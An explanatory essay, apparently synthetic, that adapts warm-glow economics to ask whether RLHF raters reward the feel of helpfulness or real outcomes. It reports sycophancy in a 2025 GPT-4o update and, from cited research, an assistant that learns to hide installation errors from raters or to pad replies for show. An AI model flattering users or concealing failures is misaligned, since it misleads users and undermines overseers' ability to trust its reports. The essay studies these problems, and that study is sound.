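# Testing whether human raters reward the feel of helpfulness or its results

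## Pure altruism, warm glow and human feedback

Human feedback consists of the ratings and choices that people give on an AI model's responses, which developers use to train or evaluate the model. Raters may be paid annotators judging a stranger's conversation or users judging their own. Most don't see what came of a response, so they may reward it for helping someone or for seeming likely to. Economists who study charity have a similar problem with donors, who may give because they want the recipient to be better off or because giving feels good. Since the early 1990s, economists have designed experiments to separate the two motives.

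Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her housing benefit has stopped, that the notice mentions a missing form, and that her rent is due in nine days. A rater has to choose between two replies. The first tells her that anyone would be frightened, that the mix-up is no reflection on her, and that she should rest and call a friend. The second offers a line of sympathy, then explains how to ask for a review, names the form, gives a deadline and drafts a letter for her.

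A rater's choice between the two replies does not show whether the rater rewarded the feel of helpfulness or an outcome. The feel of helpfulness is the impression that a reply is kind, attentive and useful, apart from any result for the recipient. An outcome is such a result, measured separately from the rating. A rater who picks the second reply may only be responding to how competent it looks, because the rater has not checked the deadline and a crisp plan with a date in it looks competent whether or not the date is right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A rater who picks the comforting reply may have liked its kindness, or may have judged, correctly, that a panicking person cannot use a plan until she has calmed down. Her being calmer the next day would count as an outcome.

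### Two reasons to give

The economist James Andreoni worked out the theory of the donor's version of this problem in two papers, published in 1989 and 1990. His donor has a fixed income and divides it between her own consumption, x, and a gift to charity, g. The total help that the charity supplies, G, is her gift plus everyone else's. A utility function ranks the possible combinations by how much she likes them. For a pure altruist it has two ingredients:

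U(x, G)

She cares about what she keeps and about how much help the recipients get, and it makes no difference to her who supplied it. An impure altruist has a third:

U(x, G, g)

*Impure Altruism and Warm Glow*, an entry in EconPort's online economics handbook, points out that the donor's own gift now enters her utility function twice, once as part of G, the total of everybody's gifts, and once as a separate term. The separate term stands for warm glow, the private satisfaction of giving, whatever the gift achieves. Andreoni also allowed for what he called egoistic preferences, with the function U(x, g), under which a donor enjoys giving but doesn't care how much help anyone receives.

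The theory doesn't specify what the warm glow consists of. It assumes only that a donor values a dollar she gives differently from a dollar someone else gives. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, describe the term as deliberately pejorative, a reminder that the notion is "something of a black box". The glow could include sympathy, guilt, obedience to a norm and the wish for approval. The feel of helpfulness is similarly mixed, since a rater may respond to warmth, fluency, length or a confident tone.

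### One dollar from somewhere else

The two utility functions predict different responses when someone else gives more. Crowd-out is the resulting fall in a person's own giving, and it is complete when she gives one dollar less for each extra dollar from others. *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017) illustrates crowd-out with a one-dollar tax, and we can work through the example numerically with a simple utility function of the kind the paper uses.

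Suppose a pure altruist has $40 and a charity already receives $10 from other people. Her utility is 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln G, where x is the money she keeps and G is the charity's total funding. The logarithms make each additional dollar matter a little less than the one before. Because she does not care whose money pays for the help, she treats her $40 and the charity's $10 as one pot of $50. With these weights, she wants 40 percent of the pot, or $20, to go to the charity. Others have already given $10, so she gives $10 and keeps $30.

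Now the government taxes her $1 and gives it to the charity. She has $39, the charity has $11 from elsewhere, and the total is still $50. She still wants the recipients to get $20 of help, so she gives $9. She still consumes $30, and the recipients still get $20. In effect, she has taken her dollar back by giving a dollar less, which is how *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni, 1993) explains the result.

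An impure altruist offsets only part of the tax. Suppose her utility function is 0.5 ln x + 0.4 ln G + 0.1 ln g, with the same $40 and the same $10 from others. She gives $16.43 before the tax and $15.64 after it, a cut of 79 cents, so the recipients end up 21 cents better off. She doesn't cut her gift by the whole dollar because she would lose the warm glow from giving that dollar, and paying the tax gives her none.

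The source of the extra dollar matters too. If a stranger gives it and the pure altruist pays no tax, her pot grows to $51 and she spends part of the extra dollar on herself. The table compares the two cases and adds a donor who feels only warm glow, with utility 0.7 ln x + 0.3 ln g.

| Donor | Gift at the start | Gift after a $1 tax passed to the charity | Gift after a stranger gives $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
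| Pure altruist | $10.00 | $9.00 | $9.40 |
| Impure altruist | $16.43 | $15.64 | $16.13 |
| Warm glow only | $12.00 | $11.70 | $12.00 |

Pure altruism implies dollar-for-dollar replacement only in the tax case, so a clean test takes the dollar from the donor as well as adding it to the charity. The donor in the last row, who feels only warm glow, ignores the stranger's dollar but responds to the tax because it leaves her poorer. With a weight of 0.8 on her own gift, she would cut it by 80 cents, almost exactly as much as the impure altruist does. Incomplete crowd-out is therefore evidence against pure altruism, but it doesn't show how much of the giving is warm glow.

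Several economists showed during the 1980s that if donors care only about the total given to charity, an assumption known as pure altruism, government grants should displace private gifts entirely. In *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, Andreoni (1990) cites much lower estimates of displacement, about 28 percent and 5 percent for charitable contributions and roughly 13 percent for public radio. Pure altruism also implies that the share of people who contribute shrinks towards zero as the population grows, which is hard to reconcile with how many people give to the American Red Cross. Andreoni therefore drops the assumption that people are indifferent between their own gifts and gifts from others or the government, and his model predicts that grants displace only part of private giving. He credits a number of similar models, some of them earlier than his own.

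The field estimates could not establish what donors want, though, because a grant might fail to displace donations for institutional reasons, such as how a radio station raises money. Andreoni therefore studied the question in the laboratory, where he could hold the institution fixed and change only the tax. Most experiments since then have found incomplete crowd-out.

### How a choice becomes training

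A rater's choice between the two replies to the woman with the stopped benefit affects more than her conversation, because developers use such choices to train language models. The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains it for statisticians. It starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text and to imitate good example answers. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. When several raters judge the same responses, developers combine their verdicts, for instance by majority vote.

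They then use the choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which responses people prefer. It is often a language model whose final layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single score, r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Training fits the scores that make the observed choices most likely. If 70 raters out of 100 choose the comforting reply, the best-fitting lead is ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

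*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies this way of turning scores into choice probabilities as the binary logit model, a standard tool in economics for analysing choices between two options. Adding 5 points to both scores changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons can determine only the gap between two replies. A high score means that raters preferred a response to its rivals, but all the candidates may still have left the woman without her benefit.

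In the last step the developers adjust the language model so that it produces higher-scoring responses. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because a model that chases the score without restraint may exploit the reward model's mistakes. For a single prompt x, with π standing for the model's probabilities over responses, the quantity to maximise is

average score − τ × KL(π, π_start)

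where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and τ sets the price of moving. At the optimum, the odds between two replies equal their starting odds multiplied by e raised to the power of the score gap divided by τ. Say the model began by producing the comforting reply and the practical one equally often. With a gap of 0.85 and τ at 0.2, the odds become roughly 70 to 1. A 70–30 split among raters has turned into something close to a fixed habit of the model.

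Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the choices. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that these methods depend on the same human judgments. Developers still collect such judgments, though they have added other training signals, such as automatic checks of mathematical answers. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes hiring crowd workers for "preference selection", and the company's public summary of the model's training data (Anthropic, 2026) lists preference data from reinforcement learning.

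### What the score contains

This procedure gives the reward model no information about why a rater made a particular choice. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the score represents whatever aspects of a response the rater happened to use. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists many things that go into that single number, including honesty, tone, format, length, taste, the annotator's psychology and culture, and even the screen layout.

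In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback, a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer, more careful and more courteous. We cannot tell from a single choice which of these qualities led the rater to prefer it.

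People may misjudge whether a reply helped them even when they are rating help they received themselves, as an episode at OpenAI suggests. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Such feedback can favour agreeable responses, and the company thought it had probably amplified the shift. The small group of users who tried the model before launch had seemed to like it. OpenAI had changed several things at once and did not isolate the effect of the clicks, so the episode was not a controlled test. Still, users who click straight after reading a reply are often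 judging advice before they can know whether it works.

### From donors to raters

Whether a taste for comforting replies is an error depends on what the developers wanted from the rater. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may judge as the designers would, supply evidence about some fact, or decide how the system should behave, with authority as representatives of the public. If the fact in question is whether the reply helped the woman keep her home, a rater swayed by its tone has given poor evidence. If the rater has authority to decide what a good reply is, a preference for kindness is a decision within that authority, and the developers have no outcome to check it against. Even then, they cannot assume the preference is settled, since Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators' responses often reflect no genuine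 preference at all.

Tests built for donors can be partly adapted to raters. The recipient's outcome takes the place of G, the total help supplied, and the feel of helpfulness takes the place of warm glow. A rater may give some weight to each, as an impure altruist does when making a gift. The budget arithmetic does not carry over directly, because economists measure how much money a donor gives up, whereas a rater gives up nothing by preferring one reply to another, and the help comes from the AI. But an experiment can still vary either the outcome or the feel of helpfulness, hold the other fixed, and check whether the ratings change.

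Economists have done this with donors in two main ways. One is to change how much help comes from elsewhere, so that the donor's gift adds less, or nothing, to what the recipient gets. With raters, that would mean varying how much help the woman already had from, say, a caseworker handling her review. The other is to change what donors know about the effect of their gift. With raters, that would mean telling only some of them whether her benefit was restored.

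## A model of what a rating responds to

A rater's choice between two replies may respond both to the outcome and to the feel of helpfulness, and a short equation can give each its own weight. Write r_A and r_B for the scores that replies A and B have with a rater, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and suppose that the gap between them is

r_A − r_B = a(Y_A − Y_B) + b(F_A − F_B)

Y_A is the outcome the rater expects reply A to produce for the recipient, and F_A is the reply's feel of helpfulness. Y_B and F_B are the same for reply B. The outcome weight, a, is the change in score when the expected outcome improves by one unit and the feel stays the same. The feel weight, b, is the change in score when the feel improves by one unit and the rater knows the outcome is the same.

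For the woman whose housing benefit has stopped, let Y be her chance of getting the benefit back in time, counted in steps of ten percentage points. Let F be a warmth score from 1 to 7 that a separate group gives each reply. Suppose the comforting reply gives her a 30 percent chance and scores 6 for warmth, and the practical reply gives her a 60 percent chance and scores 4. The comforting reply's lead is then −3a + 2b.

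If 70 raters in 100 choose the comforting reply, its lead is 0.85, but many pairs of weights produce that number. Raters who ignore the outcome (a = 0, b = 0.42) would produce it, and so would raters who care a good deal about both outcome and warmth (a = 0.45, b = 1.10). To find the weights, an experimenter can show similar raters the same two replies and tell them that applicants got their benefit back after either one. The outcome term then drops out, leaving a lead of 2b. If 90 raters in 100 now choose the comforting reply, 2b = ln 9 = 2.20, so b is 1.10, and the first comparison then gives a = 0.45. For these raters, one point of warmth counts as much as 24 percentage points of the woman's chance of getting her money.

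That calculation assumes that the raters in the original comparison knew about the 30-point gap. If they cared only about the outcome (a = 0.42, b = 0) but wrongly believed that the comforting reply gave her the better chance by 20 points, they would still have split 70–30. Y is therefore what the rater expects, which may be far from the truth.

Because the equation adds the two terms, it cannot represent a rater who cares about warmth only once the advice is sound. Erratic choices will make both weights small, so the ratio b/a is a better basis for comparing groups than either weight alone.

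*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses an equation of the same form with any number of features. For each feature of what an AI did, it multiplies how much the rater likes the feature by how strongly the rater believes it is present, then adds up the results. The belief can be wrong because the rater sees only part of what happened, or sees everything but lacks the skill to judge it, as with a long mathematical proof. In an early experiment the paper describes, people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, and they rewarded it for a grasp that hadn't happened. Lang and Forré propose crediting the feedback to the behaviour the rater believed in, so that the approval counts as evidence that people like grasping, and hovering in front of the ball gets no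 credit.

They also work out when feedback is enough to recover what a person values. Roughly, the rater's beliefs about the examples have to vary in as many directions as the features can. With only two features, outcome and feel, this condition fails if, for example, raters always expect a warmer reply to work better, by k units of outcome for each point of warmth. The score gap is then (ak + b)(F_A − F_B), and no number of ratings can separate a from b. So an experimenter needs some curt replies that raters believe will work and some warm ones that they believe will not.

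### Four reasons to prefer the warm reply

Raters might choose the comforting reply because they think kindness makes a reply better, regardless of the outcome. They might take its warmth as a sign that its advice is good. They might count the woman's comfort as part of the outcome, since a calmer night is worth something to her even if she never gets the benefit back. Or they might enjoy rewarding kindness.

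Warm glow, in Andreoni's sense, is only the enjoyment that comes from doing the giving oneself. A rater who feels it wants their own vote to send the woman the kind reply, while a rater who simply thinks that reply is better should be just as content if a colleague's vote sends it.

The reasons also belong in different parts of the equation. Taking warmth as a sign of good advice raises Y, so it belongs in the outcome term even when the inference is mistaken. Comfort belongs there too if the experimenter measures the woman's distress. If the experimenter records only whether the benefit came back, comfort ends up in b instead. Even when distress is measured, b still combines a taste for kindness with the pleasure of rewarding it, so a large feel weight is not by itself evidence of warm glow.

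There is some evidence that raters repay kindness. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Reciprocity through ratings* (Halliday and Lafky, 2019), even modest side payments from sellers to raters had large effects on the ratings. Those raters were returning a favour they had received themselves, and a user whom a chatbot has just comforted is in a similar position. An annotator reading a stranger's conversation has received nothing, and the experiment did not test whether raters repay kindness shown to somebody else.

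The available tests rule out different reasons for preferring the warm reply. An experimenter who measures outcomes separately from ratings can find out whether comfort is a real gain to the woman by asking her the next day. Telling raters what happened to her means they don't have to guess it from the reply's warmth. If their preference for the warm reply then fades, they had been treating warmth as a sign of a good outcome, although hindsight can also distort ratings. Fixing the outcome, so that raters know both replies end the same way, also removes the guesswork, but it doesn't separate the taste for kindness from warm glow.

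A crowd-out test can distinguish those last two if raters must pay to choose the kind reply. If someone else is going to comfort the woman anyway, raters who only want her to be treated kindly can keep their money, while raters who want the kindness to come from them will still pay. The test can't show whether raters value comfort as a means to a good outcome or as a good outcome in itself, because comfort from someone else makes their own less necessary in both cases.

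### What raters believe

Raters' mistaken beliefs can damage a trained model as much as a taste for warmth can. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who want only good results but see only part of what an AI did. Its model replaces the true value of each option with the value a rater expects given what the rater saw.

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant tries to install software, the installation fails, and the assistant can send the error message somewhere the user will never look. A rater who sees no error can't tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failure. If raters interpret a clean log optimistically, the assistant learns to look good by hiding errors, even though these raters have a feel weight of zero.

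Lang and colleagues prove that, when what the rater sees follows predictably from what happened, a model that is optimal for such feedback but falls short of the true optimum will show at least one of two faults. The first is deceptive inflation, in which raters overestimate the model's results by more than they would for an ideal model. This would happen if the model confidently stated the woman's deadline without checking it. The second is overjustification, in which the model sacrifices some real value to make its good work visible, for example by burying the name of the form under three paragraphs about how carefully it has considered her situation. The discrepancy disappears if raters know exactly how the model behaves and reason perfectly about the evidence, which the paper treats as unrealistic.

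A developer looking only at the finished model might not be able to tell whether raters liked the confident reply's tone or believed what it said, but the remedies differ. Raters who believed a wrong deadline need better information, such as a deadline that has been checked. If they knew the deadline was wrong and still preferred the confident reply, the developer has to give them different instructions or accept that this is what they value.

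Dandekar (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, proposes that people also judge an AI's behaviour partly by what they think it can do next. In the housing case, a comforting first reply is a sensible opening if the model will explain the review process in its second message, but a poor one if it has nothing more to offer. Two raters with identical weights could therefore disagree about the reply because they expect different things from the model.

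In a human study, Dandekar found that people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affected their preferences, and that simple interventions could change those beliefs. The paper also derives a limit on how far the trained model can go wrong, which depends on the gap between what raters believe about the agent and what they ideally would believe. In simulations, raters often did worse when they assumed that the agent would act optimally, so the ideal belief can be that the agent will make mistakes.

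Trust in AI may also affect how closely people check. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators reviewed suggestions from an AI system. Those who were more sceptical of automation and AI were more accurate, because they overlooked fewer of the system's errors. The study did not manipulate scepticism, so this result is a correlation, and sceptics may differ from other annotators in other ways.

The question raters are asked can change their answers even when their beliefs and values stay the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short stretches of a driving game with fixed rewards of minus 1 for each move, plus 1 for a coin and plus 50 for reaching the goal. Two stretches can be compared by the points collected so far or by which driver made the better decisions, and the two methods can favour different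 stretches.

Participants' choices moved close to the targeted method when the experimenters displayed the relevant calculation or trained participants to use that method. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some methods in some settings. Training did not always last. In a follow-up, participants who had to apply one method in a new domain showed no sign of using it, possibly because of fatigue.

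The game involved sequences of moves, while most language-model feedback concerns single replies, so the size of these effects may not carry over. But an estimate of a or b always depends on the question raters are asked and the screen they see. Raters asked which reply is more likely to restore the woman's benefit will probably show a larger outcome weight than raters asked which is more helpful. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that different people take "helpful" to mean informative, supportive or actionable.

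### Annotators and users

Annotators judge replies meant for strangers, so they can be altruistic in the economist's sense. Users rating their own conversations are the recipients, so there is no altruism to test. A user who pays more for a better answer is buying it for herself, because both what she keeps and what the recipient receives in the donor's utility function are now her own welfare.

For users, it is useful to compare satisfaction now with benefit later. The equation still applies, with Y as the later benefit the user expects and F as how good the reply feels when she rates it. The woman might give the comforting reply a thumbs-up on Monday and regret it the next week, after the deadline has passed. A user like her has either misjudged her own interests or reasonably chosen some relief now over a better result later. Measuring her again later would help to show which.

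Users and annotators also know different things. The woman knows how frightened she is, but an annotator has only her typed words. Perhaps neither knows whether the deadline is right. Lang and colleagues point out that people give ChatGPT a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages it has read.

The AI system's information is also incomplete. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) treats the user's beliefs, goals and emotional state as hidden from the system, which receives only text, clicks and other surface signals. A panicking user and an annoyed one might type the same message but prefer different replies. A reward model that scores only the latest visible text would give a reply the same score in both cases. The paper proposes estimating the hidden state over the course of a conversation and fitting the preferences to those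 estimates. Whether this improves the reward model's predictions of preferences depends on how accurate the estimates are.

A few users may rate responses because they hope to improve the model for other people. In this respect they resemble annotators, so researchers studying users would need to ask about this motive or rule it out.

### From a gift to a rating

Each element of a donor experiment has a possible counterpart for annotators, but ordinary rating work supplies almost none of them.

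| In a donor experiment | In an experiment with annotators | In ordinary rating work |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment: the money a donor starts with | Money the experimenter gives the rater to keep or spend | Nothing to spend |
| Gift: what the donor gives up | What the rater gives up to send the recipient a better reply | Either choice usually costs the same |
| Help from others | Help the recipient gets without this rater, for example from a caseworker | Usually unknown to the rater |
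| Total help | The recipient's measured outcome | Rarely measured |
| Price: what a dollar of help costs the donor | What the rater gives up for each unit of improvement | No price |

A rater usually gives up nothing by choosing a response, and the rating doesn't directly benefit anyone. The user in the conversation may be invented, or may have left weeks ago. Any benefit goes to future users, through a reward model that is also trained on many other people's choices. To learn whether raters care about the person receiving the response, an experimenter has to give them a choice that requires a sacrifice and affects a real person.

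Suppose an experimenter gives a rater $10 and pairs her with a real applicant. The applicant will get a mediocre reply unless the rater spends $2 to send a better one. The better reply raises the applicant's chance of success by 30 percentage points. If the rater values each point at 10 cents, the improvement is worth $3 to her and she pays. Now suppose a caseworker is already handling the review, so the better reply adds only 5 points. The improvement is worth 50 cents to her, and she keeps the $2. Another rater, who gets $2.50 worth of pleasure from the act of sending help, pays in both cases.

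The example is a flawed copy of the donor experiment because the caseworker has raised both the amount of outside help and the price of helping, from about 7 cents a point to 40. When a charity receives more money from other people, a donor's next dollar still adds a full dollar. To run the same test on raters, an experimenter must increase the outside help while keeping the gain from the better reply constant.

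Ratings change when they have consequences for the rater. Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues (2019), in *Boomerang*, studied the ratings that employers and workers give each other on an online marketplace for small jobs, where nearly everyone has a high score. They had 35 employers rate workers over three tasks. For some employers, the ratings had no effect. For the others, a top rating doubled a worker's chance of being drawn for that employer's next task, and a low rating halved it. Employers whose ratings had no effect gave the top mark to an average of 15.2 workers out of 21, compared with 8.7 for the other group.

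The researchers then asked every employer to choose privately the best of three workers, ten times. The ratings without consequences predicted 3.9 of those ten choices, little better than the 3.3 that identical ratings for everyone would have predicted. The ratings with consequences predicted 4.6. In a parallel experiment with 42 workers rating employers, adding consequences raised the number from 4.5 to 5.6. But these raters were protecting their own interests, and their ratings were compared with their private opinions rather than a measured outcome. These results support giving raters a stake, but they don't show how people rate when the consequences fall on someone else.

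Ratings can also be biased when one option takes more effort to choose than another. In *Bias in the Loop*, annotators corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. An experimenter who saw only the final labels might conclude that those annotators agreed with the AI. If the practical reply takes longer to check than the comforting one, some raters will pick the comforting one to save time, and the feel weight estimated from the equation will be too high.

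Lafky (2014), in *Why do people rate?*, comes closer to separating motives. He built an artificial market in the laboratory and changed the payoffs so that ratings could affect only buyers or only sellers. This let him separate raters' concern for future customers from their wish to reward or punish the seller. He also found that the cost of leaving a rating strongly influenced behaviour. In AI feedback, the future customers correspond to later users, but the seller has no obvious counterpart unless raters feel they are rewarding the model or the company behind it.

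### Experiments on people who train AI

In the closest existing work, people's choices cost them money and affect a recipient. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from other people and half from an AI, and received 5 percent of their winnings from one randomly drawn round. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore meant losing 15 cents if that round was drawn.

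In the first experiment, 110 participants learned that their answers would train an AI that they would face in a later session, while a control group of 103 heard nothing about training. The trainers rejected more unfair offers ($3 or less) than the control group. They could have been trying to get better offers for themselves later, so a second experiment added a group who learned that only other people would face the AI. That group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, at a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of people training an AI for themselves.

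A later result makes it less certain that this is altruism. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals, either their own or other people's. Accepting low offers would have earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from later proposers. They still rejected unfair offers, giving up money and teaching the AI to respond in a way that would leave later proposers worse off.

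*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), by the same researchers, reports five studies in which people again changed their behaviour to instil the routines they wanted in AI. In WashU's news article about the work, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool notes that the behaviour continued even when there was no longer a reason for it, and that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". Habit, anger at a bad offer and the satisfaction of standing up for fairness would all produce similar choices, so a willingness to pay is weak evidence of concern for the recipient unless the experimenter also changes how much the recipient stands to gain.

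None of these experiments varied how much help the recipients were getting from elsewhere. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a crowd-out test on people who rate or train AI. An experimenter could run one with the ultimatum game by telling some participants that many others had already trained the same AI to make fair offers, and telling the rest that its training depended mostly on them. Participants who cared only about the next players would reject fewer unfair offers when told that others had already trained the AI.

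## Measuring outcomes separately from ratings

To test whether raters reward results, an experimenter needs a measure of how the recipient fared that does not depend on the rating. Suppose the woman whose housing benefit has stopped rates a chatbot's reply and then, on the same screen, says whether it helped her. If she liked the reply, she will probably say yes whether or not her benefit is restored.

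Ratings can affect an outcome measure in less obvious ways. A welfare adviser who scores the replies may have heard which one the raters preferred. A researcher who has already seen the ratings may pick the outcome that gives the more interesting result. The experimenter can prevent both by hiding the ratings from whoever records the outcome and by naming the outcome publicly before collecting any data. People who dislike the chatbot may also drop out of the study, which is harder to prevent.

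The experimenter should also assign the replies at random. The woman receives only one reply, so nobody can observe how she would have done with the other. But if 30 of 100 applicants recover their benefit in time after getting the comforting reply, and 60 of 100 after getting the practical one, the practical reply raises the chance of success by about 30 percentage points on average.

### Four kinds of outcome

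An experimenter can check a reply against a known answer, observe what the recipient does, ask her again later, or have an expert judge the reply.

| Outcome | In the housing case | Cost | Delay | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answer | Does the deadline in the reply match the benefit rules? | Low, once someone has compiled the correct answers | None | It covers only what has a known answer, and she may never act on it |
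| Observed behaviour | Do official records show that she asked for a review? | High, if the experimenter needs her consent and access to records | Days to months | The action may do her no good |
| Delayed self-report | How distressed is she three weeks later? | Moderate | Weeks | Poor memory, a wish to justify earlier choices, and people dropping out |
| Expert judgment | Does a welfare adviser who hasn't seen the ratings expect the reply to work? | High for each reply | Hours or days | The adviser is only predicting, and a confident tone may impress experts too |

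For the woman, the obvious main outcome is whether her benefit is restored. The measures in the table are useful when that takes too long to wait for, but each captures an earlier step, and a gain at one step can disappear at the next. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI coding tools raised coding productivity, but that the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With AI agents, some of the gain was lost in code review, which took longer and more often led to revisions. Similarly, a reply that gets more applicants to file a form achieves little if the forms are rejected.

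Speed can mislead in a similar way. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as distinct from how much faster they worked. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but adds little to the project. The answers were still the workers' own estimates, which METR had earlier found can be badly wrong.

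### Estimated and measured time savings

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in their own projects. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

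A developer does each task only once, so she never sees how long it would have taken the other way. An honest estimate can therefore be far off, and the trial is not evidence that the developers were rewarding a pleasant experience. People also underestimate their gains. In a trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, participants finished a standard programming task 56 percent faster but estimated their gain at about 35 percent. Because errors run in both directions, a researcher can't correct for them by lowering every favourable estimate by the same amount.

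Even a measured outcome depends on how the researcher summarises it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, shows that the same times support both "19 percent slower" and "24 percent more hours". Suppose two similar tasks take two hours each without AI, and one hour and four hours with it. Averaging the proportional changes on a logarithmic scale shows no effect, because the halving and the doubling cancel, but the total time rises by 25 percent, from four hours to five.

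The reanalysis also finds that with so few developers, a method designed for small samples gives an interval that just includes zero effect. Because nobody did the same task both with and without AI, the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 2.6 to 82.1 percent of the tasks. A developer who thought AI had saved time on a particular task may have been right, even though it slowed the group down on average. Likewise, a rater who thinks the comforting reply was best for one particular applicant may be right, even if such replies do worse on average.

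METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. AI appeared to save about 18 percent of the time for developers who had taken part before and 4 percent for new recruits, although both intervals included a slowdown. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they consider the data unreliable. More developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the measured saving was probably too small. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and they could not reliably measure time for developers who ran several AI agents at once. The refusals are a serious problem for comparing ratings with outcomes, because developers' opinions of the tool affected whether they supplied outcome data.

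The developers' forecasts were still somewhat informative. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blog post by TFD (2026), estimates a 6 percent speed-up across all tasks but 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save substantial time. The developers may have been better at predicting where AI would help than how much.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, is METR's latest trial. METR randomly assigned participants to use Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, two Anthropic models, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A computer can time the program, so the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the model. Because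 no one worked without AI, the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working alone. But its design would suit a test of chatbot replies, because every applicant could get one of two replies and no one would have to go without help.

### A pleasant conversation and the weeks after it

Many conversations with chatbots have no outcome that can be measured as directly as a program's running time. When people talk about loneliness or a difficult boss, researchers usually have to ask them how they are doing, and their answer may depend on when they are asked.

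Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came close to varying only the feel of a chatbot. They identified a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user through humour, personal disclosure and displays of emotion. By adding or subtracting that pattern, they made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version each, and to conversations about either emotional matters or UK policy. Participants talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

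After each conversation, participants rated the model on scales from 0 to 100. They rated the warmer versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the colder ones, but only 0.2 points more helpful, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These users seem to have distinguished between enjoying a model and finding it useful. The result is evidence against assuming that helpfulness ratings always depend heavily on feel, at least when users can rate separately how much they liked the model, which they can't do in the many feedback systems that offer only a single thumbs-up.

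The warmer versions' lead on engagement also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences of the kind developers use for training overestimate how much people will like such behaviour later. Even early on, participants preferred a moderately warm model to a very warm one.

People felt better right after talking to a warmer model, by about 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month. At the end, questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact showed no discernible difference between warmer and colder versions. For emotional health, the estimated difference was zero, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial rules out all but very small average effects over that period.

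The researchers included one behavioural measure. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 percent did. Those who did also reported much more distress at parting. Choosing to stay is better evidence of attachment than a survey answer because people had to give up time to do it, but it doesn't show whether the attachment was good for them.

Participants rated each conversation without knowing how they would feel at the end of the month. Someone who liked the warm model may have expected it to do her good, or may have only wanted a pleasant ten minutes. Participants did not have to choose between enjoyment and later health, so the trial gives no estimate of how they would weigh the two.

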